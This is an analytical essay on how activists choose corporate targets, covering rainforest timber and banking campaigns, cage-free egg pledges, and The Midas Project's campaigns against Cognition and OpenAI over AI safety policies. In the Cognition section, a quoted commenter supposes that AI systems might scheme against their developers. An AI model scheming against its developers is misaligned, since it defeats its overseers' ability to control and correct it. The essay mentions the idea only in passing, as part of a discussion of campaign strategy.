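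Boise Cascade is the closest example of a large, unwilling target. It was the biggest logger on American public land and the biggest distributor of old-growth wood from the Great Bear, and it wrote to RAN's main donors urging them to stop giving. RAN targeted Boise's customers instead, and Kinko's, L.L. Bean and the University of Texas, among others, cancelled all or part of their contracts. Lowe's, Home Depot's largest competitor, had promised to stop selling old-growth wood and needed suppliers that would let it keep that promise, so its chief executive called Boise's. Boise gave in in September 2003, four years after Home Depot. In 1998, RAN would not have had a major customer with such a promise to help it put pressure on Boise. This is a reason to press big retailers before a stubborn supplier, but it does not show whether RAN should have started with the biggest retailer or the most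 willing one.

In the spring of 1997, more than 400 small buyers (architects, contractors and landscapers) also pledged to avoid old-growth redwood, and Home Depot dropped it within months. The pledges may have helped, but RAN's members were sending their letters at the same time.

The speed of each concession is limited evidence about which firm to target first, because the companies faced different demands. Starbucks took five months from the first letter, Home Depot took ten months from the launch of the national protests, and Citigroup, which had shown the least willingness beforehand, took 45 months. A campaigner who targets the most responsive firm first would have predicted that order. But Global Exchange asked Starbucks only to stock another kind of coffee, while RAN asked Citigroup to turn away borrowers, and the difference in cost could produce the same order by itself.

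A company's size did affect how much its concession was worth. After the retailers' pledges, some of the largest loggers in the Great Bear agreed to a moratorium in the areas most critical for conservation, and North American timber companies had a new commercial reason to seek certification. A small shop's orders could not have had these effects. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, size clearly raised γ, the value of each unit of change, but its effect on p, the probability of winning, is still unknown.

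### Which competitors followed

RAN contacted Home Depot's ten largest competitors immediately after the pledge. Lowe's had either already decided to act or decided very quickly. Benac writes that Lowe's called RAN the next day to make a deal, and Krill writes that within two months it made a written commitment to a stronger and faster policy. The table shows how long each follower took after the leader's concession and what pressure it faced.

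| Follower | Delay | Separate pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lowe's | Under two months | Contact from RAN, but no protests |
| Six more of the top ten home improvement chains | Within about 17 months | Letters and calls, then protests against chains that did not respond |
| Centex and Kaufman & Broad, homebuilders | Seven months | Yes; they agreed a week before planned protests |
| Bank of America | Four months | Yes |
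| Procter & Gamble, owner of Folgers coffee | Three years and five months | Yes, from campaigners and shareholders |
| Dunkin' Donuts | About four years | Mainly competition with Starbucks |

Lowe's is the best example of spillover, but the threat of a campaign probably influenced it more than admiration for Home Depot did, as Baron's 2016 model would predict. RAN had just beaten the largest chain in the business, so its threats against smaller chains were credible. A win over a small retailer that gave in easily would have frightened Lowe's less. Pledges later spread among food companies too, again with campaigners ready to press the next firm.

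The commitments also grew quickly. By early 2001, the companies that had agreed to phase out endangered wood accounted for over 20 percent of the wood sold in the United States, about twice Home Depot's share of the lumber market. RAN and its allies had to work for most of that increase, although each later company took less effort to persuade.

Starting with the market leader saved campaigners less work in banking. In Democracy Now!'s *Rainforest Action Network Declares Victory* (2004), broadcast the day Citigroup announced its policy, Hogue named ten more financial companies with no environmental policies. Bank of America, one of those companies, published guidelines that May that went further than Citigroup's. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, also on the list, had policies by 2006. Shortly after the 2003 ceasefire, ten banks, including Citigroup, jointly adopted the Equator Principles,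 voluntary standards for the social and environmental effects of large projects in developing countries. Because they acted together, none had to worry about losing those projects to the others in the group.

Spillover was slowest in coffee, where Global Exchange had to run another campaign to reach Folgers. Dunkin' Donuts acted because Starbucks had done so little. According to Mark Inman, a coffee roaster quoted in Time's *Trade*, the chain's managers saw Starbucks "waffling on Fair Trade" and took the lead. If Starbucks had gone further in keeping its promise, Dunkin' Donuts might have seen less to gain.

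### What the companies delivered

Starbucks kept to the terms of its deal. According to Utne Reader's *A Cuppa Justice*, it had agreed to offer Fair Trade whole beans at every store that sold beans, and to brew Fair Trade coffee only if a customer asked. The beans arrived on 4 October 2000. In 2001 the company bought 653,000 pounds of Fair Trade coffee, according to Trellis' *Starbucks asks industry to support fair trade initiatives*, nearly nine times its purchase before the concession. But in 2004 only about 1 percent of its coffee was Fair Trade, and activists were asking for 5 percent. Their original demand had specified where Starbucks must sell the coffee but not how much it must buy. Harris (2023), in *Corporate campaigns work*, judged that pressure had probably accelerated Fair Trade purchasing at Starbucks and other chains, which seems about right.

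Home Depot changed more. Jarvis said that before the campaign, employees asked where the lumber came from would answer, "The loading dock." By 2004 the company could trace all its wood, down to the broom handles. It cut purchases of Indonesian lauan, a tropical hardwood, by 70 percent, according to TTJ's *Do better on sustainable wood, greens tell Home Depot*, but it planned to keep importing some. It also missed its deadline and was still selling some old-growth wood in 2003. Companies could also dispute which forests were "endangered". Two of the chains that followed Home Depot, Wickes Lumber and Lanoga, claimed that the Great Bear was not.

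The promise held up poorly. In May 2022, 64.7 percent of votes at the annual meeting backed a request for a report on how Home Depot could do more to keep deforestation out of its supply chain, according to IR Impact's *Home Depot shareholders back deforestation and racial equity proposals* (2022). The 1999 resolution, which won 11 percent, had asked for a phase-out, a bigger request than a report, so comparing the two votes overstates the change in shareholders' views. In *Home Depot*, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that took part in the original campaign, described the company's approach over the previous 23 years as "decidedly hands-off." Home Depot responded to the vote with a new forestry policy, which NRDC argued was a step in the wrong direction in *On Forests, Home Depot Fails to Meet the Moment*. NRDC is an advocate, not a neutral auditor, but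 it had good reason to want its own victory to look like a success, which makes its criticism more credible.

Citigroup's record is the hardest to check. Brune acknowledged that RAN never carried out a formal audit, because banks would not show it their loan portfolios. In 2011 RAN announced that the bank was breaking its promise and had raised $34 billion for coal and oil companies the year before. In March 2024 Citigroup and three other large American banks left the Equator Principles, although all four said the principles would still inform their decisions (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BofA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*). That December Citigroup left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the industry's largest climate group.

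Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), a yearly report by RAN and other groups, has the best recent figures. Citigroup's financing of fossil fuel companies fell from $47.6 billion in 2021 to $30.6 billion in 2023, then rose to $45.3 billion in 2025, the fifth-highest total of any bank. Citigroup could have provided these sums without breaking its 2004 policy, which restricted lending in sensitive places but set no limit on fossil fuel finance as a whole. The figures do show that the policy did little to constrain the larger business RAN had objected to. Twenty-six of the 65 largest banks cut their fossil fuel financing in 2025, yet the combined total for all 65 rose by almost 8 percent, to $906 billion. Other banks may have taken on some of the business that those 26 gave up, but rising demand for loans would produce the same pattern.

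Climate groups had meanwhile chosen Citigroup again. In the summer of 2024 they blockaded its New York headquarters, and an organiser, Renata Pumarol, told Common Dreams that they picked the bank both because it was a bad actor and because it might respond to pressure. She said it had been the first Wall Street bank to restrict its business partners' gun sales, and its chief executive had expressed interest in changing course on climate. Citigroup was therefore a good target by size, conduct and how willing it seemed to change, but this time it did not give way. Tyler Johnston offered a likely reason in a comment on Harris's post: the profits from selling more oil often vastly exceed what bad publicity can cost. A bank that earns fees from those sales makes a similar calculation, so Citigroup's concessions on demands that cost it less were a poor guide to how it would respond to this one.

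## Cage-free egg campaigns: the order in which companies were pressed

Egg campaigners asked caterers, restaurants, food manufacturers and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from hens in battery cages, which give each bird less room than a sheet of paper. This was a much cheaper concession than giving up fossil fuel lending. More than 200 American companies agreed within about two years, and The Midas Project later modeled its campaign against Cognition, an AI company, on these campaigns. The egg campaigners looked for willing companies, but they also looked for enormous ones, and they campaigned publicly only against companies that had refused or not replied. The common explanation that they succeeded by starting with the companies most likely to concede is therefore only partly right.

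### The demand and its cost

Each company promised to buy only cage-free eggs by a set date, usually 2025. A cage-free hen can spread her wings and perch, but she normally still lives in a crowded barn, and some activists and small farmers thought such a modest demand betrayed the hens. *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* (Brulliard, 2016) reported that an industry-backed study had found more deaths in cage-free barns. Campaigners replied that the farmers in the study were new to the system. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds many of the campaigns, cites an estimate by the Welfare Footprint Project that moving hens out of cages cuts their time in "disabling pain" by 64 percent.

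Estimates of the cost differed. The industry-backed study found that production cost 36 percent more without cages, while campaigners cited studies that found a difference of 12 to 15 cents a dozen. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports a difference of 19 cents a dozen in 2025. At that rate, Aramark's 230 million eggs a year would cost about $3.6 million more. Tod MacKenzie, Aramark's head of public affairs, called the premium "hefty" but would not disclose it to Shanker (2015, *How the Humane Society convinced nearly 100 food companies*). Still, a company could estimate the cost before it agreed, and it had years to find suppliers.

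### The cascade of 2015 and 2016

Campaigners had won smaller concessions for a decade. Whole Foods and Unilever promised to go fully cage-free, while Burger King and the pancake chain IHOP promised to make 2 to 5 percent of their eggs cage-free. In 2008 Californians voted for Proposition 2, which required farmers to give hens room to turn around and stretch. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States (HSUS) made a deal with the egg producers' trade association. HSUS stopped campaigning for ballot measures, and the two groups lobbied together for a national law requiring larger cages. Congress refused to pass one, the deal ended in 2014, and campaigners turned back to companies.

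Campaigners began with food service companies, which run canteens for universities, hospitals and offices. According to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, they then moved to fast food, manufacturers and finally grocers, so that companies in each sector would feel pressure to keep up with their direct competitors.

| Date | Companies that pledged |
|---|---|
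| February 2015 | Sodexo (food service) |
| Early 2015 | Aramark and Compass Group (food service) |
| September 2015 | McDonald's, for North America |
| Following months | Taco Bell, Wendy's and other fast food chains |
| By the end of 2015 | Costco (grocery) |
| Spring 2016 | Safeway, Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart (grocery) |
| Rest of 2016 | The remainder of the 25 largest grocers, and most of the 20 largest restaurant chains and 20 largest food manufacturers |

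The campaigns followed the planned order only loosely, since many manufacturers pledged no earlier than the big grocers. But food service clearly came first, and it was a sensible place to start. Three food service companies together bought more than a billion eggs a year. Students had spent a decade pressing universities to go cage-free, which also put pressure on the caterers that ran their dining halls. Diners in a canteen don't see a separate price for the eggs, and most don't see the eggs either, since about 200 million of Aramark's 230 million were liquid, according to Charity Entrepreneurship.

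Campaigners used each pledge to win the next. HSUS staff told Animal Charity Evaluators that the first victory in a sector is the hardest, so they needed a leader to go first and show competitors that the change was workable. In an earlier campaign against gestation crates, the narrow pens that confine breeding pigs, those leaders were McDonald's in restaurants, Compass in food service, ConAgra in manufacturing and Safeway in groceries. When a company pledged to switch to cage-free eggs, campaigners bought advertisements praising it in magazines such as *Supermarket News* and *Restaurant News*, where its competitors would see them.

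Early pledges also made later ones cheaper to keep. The small promises from Burger King and IHOP led their suppliers to build some cage-free barns, and the suppliers could then expand more easily when bigger customers came. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, a concession made the next firm more likely to concede because refusing became more embarrassing and agreeing became cheaper.

The spillover may have continued with little further help. Open Philanthropy gave the campaign groups $3 million for this work, mostly in 2016, and later wrote that much or all of the success may have been inevitable once companies had made the early pledges. A funder has little reason to play down its own grants, so the admission deserves some weight. It suggests that the choice of the first few companies mattered more than the choice of later ones.

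### Private talks before public campaigns

Before launching a public campaign, campaigners usually tried to meet the company and show it what they had planned. Many companies committed at that point. Those that refused faced petitions, protests outside their restaurants and advertisements around their headquarters. Campaigners also had letters from Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling for especially tough cases.

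In 2016 The Humane League founded the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that now runs cage-free campaigns around the world. Aaron Ross, who leads its corporate strategy, told Open Philanthropy that the coalition wins the overwhelming majority of its commitments by negotiation, without a campaign. A Turkish member group won its first few commitments with some emails and one or two conversations. By contrast, the Japanese restaurant company Toridoll ignored a request for a meeting. It became the coalition's first public target among multinationals based in Asia, and soon came back to negotiate.

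The companies that campaigners attacked in public were mostly ones that had refused, because the willing ones had already agreed in private. As with the boycott data, newspaper records would make the campaigners look much more inclined to target stubborn companies than they were.

The list of pledges misleads in the opposite direction, because it shows the order in which companies conceded, not the order in which campaigners chose them. If a group writes to 50 companies on the same day, the willing ones will answer first, and anyone reading the dates will think the group started with them.

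Private talks worked because companies believed the threat behind them. Lewis Bollard, who runs Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, told Brulliard that The Humane League went "one company at a time" and made clear that it would campaign until the company changed. Because of that reputation, the group had to campaign against very few companies.

### Willing companies and large ones

When The Humane League did choose public targets, it looked for companies whose policies affected many animals and that were vulnerable, for example because competitors had already adopted the policy, staff told Animal Charity Evaluators in 2014. It chose countries in much the same way, by where it could help the most animals and win most easily. This is close to the calculation in the potting compost example, which multiplied the harm each firm did by its chance of conceding. A campaigner who follows it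 will pass over both a very willing company that buys few eggs and a very large one that will never concede.

HSUS stressed volume as its reason for approaching Aramark. It also had grounds for optimism, because MacKenzie had worked with HSUS on animal welfare at his previous employer, the owner of IHOP. Sodexo had shown even more willingness. In July 2012 it promised to phase out gestation crates, and a month later it promised to switch to cage-free shell eggs, the whole eggs that shoppers buy. These made up only about 15 percent of the eggs it used. In February 2015 Sodexo extended the promise to liquid eggs, and activists regard that pledge as the catalyst for the rest.

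McDonald's was the largest egg buyer in America, but it had also already switched to cage-free eggs in its British restaurants. When the head of its British business became chief executive of the whole company, British campaigners contacted him. HSUS and its allies therefore had good evidence that McDonald's could make the change and that he had seen it done.

Carrefour is a better test, because campaigners knew less about how it would respond. It was the largest or second-largest retailer in France, where no major company had a cage-free policy. In September 2016 Ross flew to Paris and told its executives that if they refused, protesters in chicken costumes would appear at their headquarters and shops, and the coalition would try to make their brand synonymous with animal cruelty. The two sides could not agree on a deadline and Ross left deflated, but Carrefour gave in a few months later.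 The other top five French retailers followed within months.

Ross said that the campaigners "didn't really know what to expect in France". They chose Carrefour, a giant, because they thought its competitors would copy it, which makes this the clearest leader-first decision in the egg campaigns. They still had some basis for the choice, since L214, a respected French animal welfare group, already had a relationship with Carrefour and took part in the talks.

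The early pledges from the most willing companies also count against a rule of always pressing the most responsive firm first. Whole Foods and Unilever pledged years before Sodexo, but cage-free pledges covered less than 5 percent of American hens before 2015, and the rush came only after the big caterers and McDonald's had pledged. Two other changes explain part of this timing. HSUS had spent 2011 to 2014 mostly on pigs, and on 1 January 2015 California began to enforce its rules on all eggs sold in the state. The comparison is therefore only moderate evidence that the size of these companies caused the rush.

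### Praise for companies that move

Campaigners thanked companies even for small steps. When the drive-in chain Sonic set a goal of 5 percent cage-free eggs in 2011, HSUS staff went to its shareholders' meeting to thank the company. When Dunkin' Donuts raised its goal from 5 to 10 percent in 2015, HSUS again gave the chain credit but made clear that it wanted more. Campaigners also filed "laudatory" shareholder proposals, which thanked companies for their work on animal welfare, to help executives think of their firms as friendly to animals.

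A company that kept its promise could expect the group to leave it alone on that issue. The Humane League has sometimes agreed to take down its campaign material in exchange for public reports on progress. Each year the Open Wing Alliance praises companies that deliver as "Early Birds" and shames rivals that don't as "Bad Eggs", according to The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025). Carrefour became friendly enough with the coalition that it proposed switching its quail eggs too, which nobody had campaigned for.

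This restraint applied only to the egg demand. Aramark had made an egg pledge, but The Humane League still chose it as the first target of its later campaign on chickens raised for meat. A manager who expected the egg pledge to end the pressure would have been disappointed. This is an example of the hold-up problem, although many companies still agreed to the second demand.

The groups also divided the work. Animal Charity Evaluators distinguishes groups that build professional relationships with food companies from groups that use public pressure. HSUS leaned towards building relationships. Its staff often began with a polite email to the chief executive, avoided blame, and held multi-day sessions each year to help food buyers write workable policies. The Humane League relied more on the threat of a campaign. As in Baron, Neale and Rao's model, a company under threat from one group had a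 reason to settle with the other. Open Philanthropy funded both groups.

The division between the two kinds of group was never strict. HSUS published undercover videos from egg farms, and Ross wore a tailored suit when threatening Carrefour. Nobody has compared sectors or countries that had both kinds of group with those that didn't, so almost all the evidence that the combination helped comes from people who took part.

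### Pledges kept and broken

By September 2025 companies had made more than 2,750 cage-free pledges worldwide and fulfilled about 1,400 of them, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*. Sarfas (2025) reported in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had met 92 percent of the pledges due by 2024. But 1,116 pledges, including many of the biggest American ones, fell due at the end of 2025. As of February 2026 companies had met only 64 percent of all pledges due by then, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*.

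The 64 percent rate includes all the older pledges, so it overstates how many of the 2025 pledges companies met. About 1,330 pledges were due before 2025, judging by the number fulfilled and the 92 percent rate. Adding the 1,116 due in 2025 gives roughly 2,450, and 64 percent of those, or about 1,570, were fulfilled. About 1,240 of the fulfilled pledges would be older ones, which leaves about 330, so companies had met only around three in ten of the pledges due in 2025. Each pledge counts equally, however many eggs the company buys, so none of these rates is a share of eggs.

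The hens themselves provide a better measure. Bollard and Buckland compare the share living outside cages in mid-2025 with the share a decade earlier.

| | About 2015 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 45% |
| Europe | 44% | 62% |
| Britain | 50% | 82% |

Faunalytics gives a lower American starting point, 6 percent, so the rise may have been steeper. The American cage-free share reached about 48 percent in May 2026, according to Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. Agri-Pulse (2026) reported 146 million cage-free hens that March, 16 percent more than a year before. The industry has changed enormously in ten years, but the cage-free share is still well short of the 75 percent that one researcher estimated companies would need to keep their promises.

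Manufacturers and some restaurant chains have mostly kept their cage-free pledges. McDonald's has finished its transition, and Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey's say they now use only cage-free eggs, as The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) reports. Chick-fil-A says it may miss its end-of-2026 deadline because of bird flu.

The big grocers did worst at keeping their pledges. Walmart backed away first, Kroger soon followed, and Target waited until it could cite bird flu and high prices. Ahold Delhaize postponed its deadline by seven years, and Albertsons quietly dropped its promise to reach 100 percent. Grocers have the hardest task because their customers see caged and cage-free eggs side by side at different prices, while people buying biscuits don't compare the eggs used to make them. But Costco, Trader Joe's and Whole Foods have stopped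 selling caged eggs. The grocers that failed were also among the last to pledge, after months of pressure, and may never have been as willing as the companies that pledged earlier.

Companies that pledged early did not always keep their promises either. In November 2026 campaigners named ten multinationals that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 and had not confirmed doing so in Asia, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026). The list included Aramark, Sodexo and Unilever, three of the earliest to pledge. Unilever reports that its eggs are 100 percent cage-free in Europe and North America but, by its latest figure, only 7 percent cage-free in Asia and Oceania. It has said it will end its global commitment. Sodexo has extended its timeline to as late as 2035 in some countries. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2 percent of its American hotels met its commitment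 in 2025, but none in Greater China did. Companies seem to have kept their promises best where campaigners were strong and cage-free eggs were plentiful.

Now that most deadlines have passed, the groups target the companies that have fallen furthest short of their pledges, which is closer to a laggard-first rule. American campaigners began with Ahold Delhaize and with Subway, which had published no progress update for years. In June 2026 The Humane League escalated a campaign against Harris Teeter, a premium grocer owned by Kroger (*Kroger-Owned Premium Grocer, Harris Teeter, Faces National Pressure and Public Accountability Campaign*, 2026). A premium grocer presumably has more of an image to lose than its parent company. Animal Equality's *Kroger's reputation is on Keith's watch* (2026) asks supporters to write to Keith Dailey, an executive who helps to shape Kroger's image as a responsible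 company. The broken pledge makes these campaigns easier to explain to the public because the company set the standard itself.

### How much the campaigns caused

Farms were already moving hens out of cages before 2015, and laws also encouraged the change. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps to found new charities, tried to estimate how much campaigns had added. By 2018, about 16 percent of American eggs were cage-free. The earlier trend, price changes and shoppers' growing willingness to pay explained about 6 percentage points of that, leaving 10 that campaigns might have caused. Charity Entrepreneurship also calculated a lower figure of about 2 points. It used an estimate by the research group Founders Pledge that each Humane League campaign brought a company's commitment forward by 1 to 1.5 years, and applied this to the 111 pledges of 2017 and 2018.

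The top of the 2-to-10-point range is certainly too high, because it attributes everything left over to campaigns, including the effect of Proposition 2. Charity Entrepreneurship also ran the calculation for 2015, when bird flu killed about 12 percent of American laying hens and narrowed the price gap between caged and cage-free eggs. Almost nothing was left to attribute to campaigns that year, but most companies had only just pledged, and few had changed what they bought.

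Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years, which found that each additional pledge was associated with an increase of 0.035 percentage points in cage-free housing, after controlling for legislation. At that rate, 200 American pledges would account for 7 percentage points, which is within Charity Entrepreneurship's range. But the average pledge across 44 countries is a poor proxy for one from Walmart, and companies may have pledged where cage-free farming was about to grow anyway.

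The timing of the pledges is more persuasive. Founders Pledge found that many large companies announced theirs right after a campaign against them, some in joint press releases with the campaigners, and that pledges dried up in periods without campaigns. Campaigns very probably caused most of the pledges, but it is much less certain how many hens left cages as a result.

Laws may now account for a large part of the American total. Ten states ban battery cages, and bans on selling caged eggs were due to cover nearly a quarter of the population by 2026, according to Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*. If people in those states eat as many eggs as people elsewhere, the bans could explain about half of the 48 percent. Bollard and Buckland concede that Walmart, Kroger and the other laggards may owe most of their progress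 to such laws.

They also found that Target's cheapest dozen cage-free eggs cost $4.69 in Chicago, where its cheapest caged dozen cost $2.99. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as caged eggs in Chicago. Target blamed high prices for missing its cage-free pledge, but the Michigan law evidently constrained the company more than its public promise did.

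The effects of campaigns and laws are hard to separate completely, since each helped the other. Proposition 2 pushed producers to change before the companies pledged, and producers who had invested in cage-free barns later had a reason to support bans that applied to their competitors. Laws can also be delayed, as pledges are. In 2025 Arizona's governor postponed that state's ban by seven years.

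### Why the method suited eggs

The campaigners' next demand shows which features of the egg campaign mattered. Companies that sign the Better Chicken Commitment, launched in 2016, pledge to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat. The same groups used the same methods to press many of the same companies to sign it, but by February 2026 companies had met only 6 percent of the pledges due by 2025.

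Production cost does not obviously explain the difference. Meeting the chicken standard raises producers' costs by 6 to 22 percent, while American egg producers estimate that cage-free housing adds 8 to 19 percent or more. But many restaurants spend far more on chicken than on eggs, so a similar percentage increase can add much more to their bill. A caterer could absorb a few million dollars in extra egg costs, which would not grow over time.

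The cage-free and chicken demands differ more in how easily an outsider can check them. Cage-free compliance depends on whether a barn has cages. The chicken standard has five parts, covering space, housing, slaughter, breed and outside auditing, and a company can make progress on some while ignoring the most expensive, which is usually the switch to slower-growing breeds. Three quarters of the companies with chicken pledges due by 2025 had published nothing about their progress. Campaigners who cannot tell whether a company has complied do not know when to praise it or resume the campaign.

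The method also needs a few large companies competing for the same customers. In France, five retailers watched each other so closely that when one conceded, the others followed. In India, many small sellers trade eggs informally, so campaigners have no large retailer like Carrefour to press and no rivals that would follow it. Animal Charity Evaluators adds that campaigns work better where there are too many producers to band together against the retailers, though it bases some of these conditions on theory and expert opinion.

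Competition can undo a cascade of commitments as well as start one. In one American study, 55 percent of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs. While every big grocer was moving towards the same deadline, none risked losing those shoppers to a rival selling cheaper eggs. When Walmart backed away from the deadline, the other grocers faced that risk, and Kroger backed away soon afterwards.

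## The Midas Project's campaign against Cognition

Tyler Johnston worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League before founding The Midas Project in early 2024 to try the same method on AI companies. That June, in *Announcing The Midas Project* (2024), he named the group's first major target as Cognition, a start-up that had built an autonomous coding agent called Devin.

Cognition's Devin could browse the web and write and run code on its own. Cognition was less than a year old, but investors already valued it at $2 billion. It had published nothing about how it tested for misuse or accidents and did not answer The Midas Project's emails. The group demanded that Cognition publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which tests and safeguards apply as a company's models become more capable. Supporters could sign a petition, spread the campaign on social media, or email and phone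 people with a stake in the company.

Johnston thought that regulation was the best remedy for AI risks but was coming too slowly. Consumers told pollsters that the industry should slow down, but had no easy way to express this through their purchases. Other activists either dismissed the companies' own safety policies or demanded a worldwide halt. Johnston sat on the board of PauseAI, which wants such a halt, but he also saw room for a smaller demand, that the least responsible companies catch up with the industry's standard.

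### Why Johnston chose a small laggard

When a commenter asked why he had picked Cognition, Johnston gave three criteria. The company made a high-risk product, it was far behind other companies on safety, and it was "small enough that they can’t afford to ignore this". The first two criteria are a laggard-first rule. The third is a form of responsive-first, but Johnston judged responsiveness by the company's size, not by any sign of willingness. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, he had some reason to think that harming Cognition would take little effort (a low β), but no evidence that its managers were likely to give in (a high p).

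Johnston expected larger targets to take more effort to beat, and he wanted more supporters and a stronger reputation before taking on the biggest companies. Animal groups had started by persuading local restaurants to drop foie gras and had worked up to McDonald's. In Baron's 2009 model, weak groups also start with the easier firm, but that firm is the better-behaved one. Johnston had recently argued, in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, that activists should avoid punishing companies for partial progress. Targeting Cognition was consistent with that argument because the company had made no visible progress.

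The commenter objected that the companies training the underlying models mattered far more. Cognition built its product on other firms' models and, the commenter guessed, used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train them. The commenter argued that much of the danger from AI systems that scheme against their developers would come from labs using their own models for AI research. Companies like Cognition would probably be bought or fade away, and it was unclear whether better tools for running agents made the world less safe. Johnston broadly agreed about which companies mattered most but replied that his group had to start small. He hoped it would grow quickly, because there was less time to act on AI than there had been on animal farming.

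His reply holds only if a win over Cognition would have helped the group against larger companies. A win would have given the group a record of success, but it would have been a poor precedent, because nearly all the leading AI companies had already published the kind of policy Cognition lacked. The egg campaigners used each pledge to get the next company to do something new. A pledge from Cognition would only have brought it up to the existing standard, and could at most have embarrassed other companies that still had no policy.

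### From Cognition to OpenAI

Cognition does not appear to have conceded or even replied. It published product news in late 2024 and made Devin generally available that December. The AI Agent Index's entry *Devin*, written after the campaign began, lists the company's safety policies as "Unknown". By March 2026, The Midas Project's home page described several of its projects but did not mention Cognition. Johnston had said the group would not let up until it won. If the group quietly gave up, other companies have less reason to believe its threats.

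Two of his criteria look doubtful in hindsight. Devin completed three of the 20 coding tasks researchers gave it, according to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*, so the early product was probably less dangerous than its reputation suggested. Cognition could also evidently ignore the campaign without serious financial harm. It later raised $400 million at a valuation of $10.2 billion, according to remio's *Cognition AI Backs Devin AI Coding Agent With $400M*. That was about five times its value when the campaign began. Small companies may have less money to fight a campaign, but they also tend to have less of a public image to damage, which is why sweatshop activists left Tultex alone.

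The group then moved to much larger companies. Sixteen companies had promised at a 2024 summit in South Korea to adopt policies on dangerous capabilities, and the group's Seoul Tracker recorded which had done so. Its main target became OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit and wanted to restructure. In June 2025 the group helped launch the OpenAI Files, a collection of documented concerns about the company's leadership and governance. Johnston told The Tech Oversight Project (2025) that the nonprofit structure gave OpenAI a legal duty to humanity. More than 10,000 people, including Nobel laureates and former employees, signed a joint open letter asking the company seven questions about its plans.

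OpenAI was therefore a very different target from Cognition. It was one of the most important developers, it had made promises that outsiders could hold it to, and it needed state officials to allow its restructuring. None of this implied its managers were willing to concede.

OpenAI served subpoenas on Johnston and his group during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Johnston said they amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended a similar subpoena to Encode, another small nonprofit, as a standard way to find out whether it was working with competitors. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly disagreed with his employer, writing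 that "this doesn’t seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, a legal demand can harm a group that relies mostly on volunteers far more than it harms the company that sends it.

In 2026 the group twice accused OpenAI of breaking a new California law on AI safety and began investigating the industry's lobbying. In April, Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reported that a super PAC linked to OpenAI appeared to be funding a news site that attacked critics of the AI industry. According to Tom's Hardware, the site had used an automated system to publish 94 articles since late December. Little of this work resembles the egg campaigns, in which a company could end the pressure by agreeing to one clear demand.

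### What conceding costs in a race

Before founding the group, Johnston doubted whether the method would work on AI. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and can estimate the increase in advance. An AI company that adopts a costly safeguard may fall behind its rivals, and Johnston saw no clear limit to the resulting losses. He gave the example of Google, which was alarmed when rivals released chatbots even though it had more than 90 percent of the search market. If leading in AI is worth as much as the companies believe, a campaign would have to threaten them with enormous losses to win any concession that slowed them down.

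Johnston became less certain of this after someone pointed out that any delay hurts a company in a race, including delays that activists cause. A threat to delay a company by a few months could then be very powerful.

Suppose meeting a demand would delay a company by four weeks, while a campaign over it would delay the company by one week and cost it $90 million in lost subscriptions. If each week of delay costs $20 million, conceding costs $80 million and refusing costs $110 million, so the company concedes. If the race intensifies and each week costs $100 million, conceding costs $400 million and refusing costs only $190 million, so the company refuses. Lost sales matter less to the decision as each week becomes more valuable, so in an intense race activists win only if they can delay the company for about as long as their demand would.

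As Johnston noted, his argument assumes that the safeguards are burdensome. Writing a safety policy takes little effort, so the argument does not explain why Cognition ignored his group. It does suggest that labs will be more willing to publish policies than to delay a release because of them.

Johnston also worried that activists had few precise demands to make. Nobody had settled which tests a lab should run or who should run them, and companies are happy to make vague promises. Chicken welfare campaigners had a similar problem when they did not yet know which slower-growing breeds were best. They asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier approved once it finished its research. He wanted a trusted body to approve AI tests in the same way, so that labs could commit to them before anyone had worked out the details.

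### Employees, regulators and investors

Another commenter on Johnston's announcement thought that AI companies worry less about their public image than about losing employees to rivals or facing new regulation. The commenter suggested that campaigners address employees, regulators and investors more than the public. Johnston agreed with much of this. The race between labs is another reason to think the commenter is right, since consumers can mostly only reduce a lab's revenue, while employees who leave and officials who block a release can delay it.

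The commenter also doubted that campaigns could influence companies that, like Cognition, sell to other businesses. Johnston replied that animal groups had done best with caterers, which can lose a multimillion-dollar contract if a single hospital or university objects, and the commenter conceded the point. But universities cared about eggs partly because their students did, while the companies that bought Devin probably heard little from their own customers about how Cognition tested it.

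Employees have had some success. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. According to AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, OpenAI then dropped the terms from future contracts and released most former employees from them, and Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements. The change required little of the companies and did not slow their research, so it is weak evidence that employees could win a larger concession. Publicity also contributed, so the employees' own influence is hard to measure.

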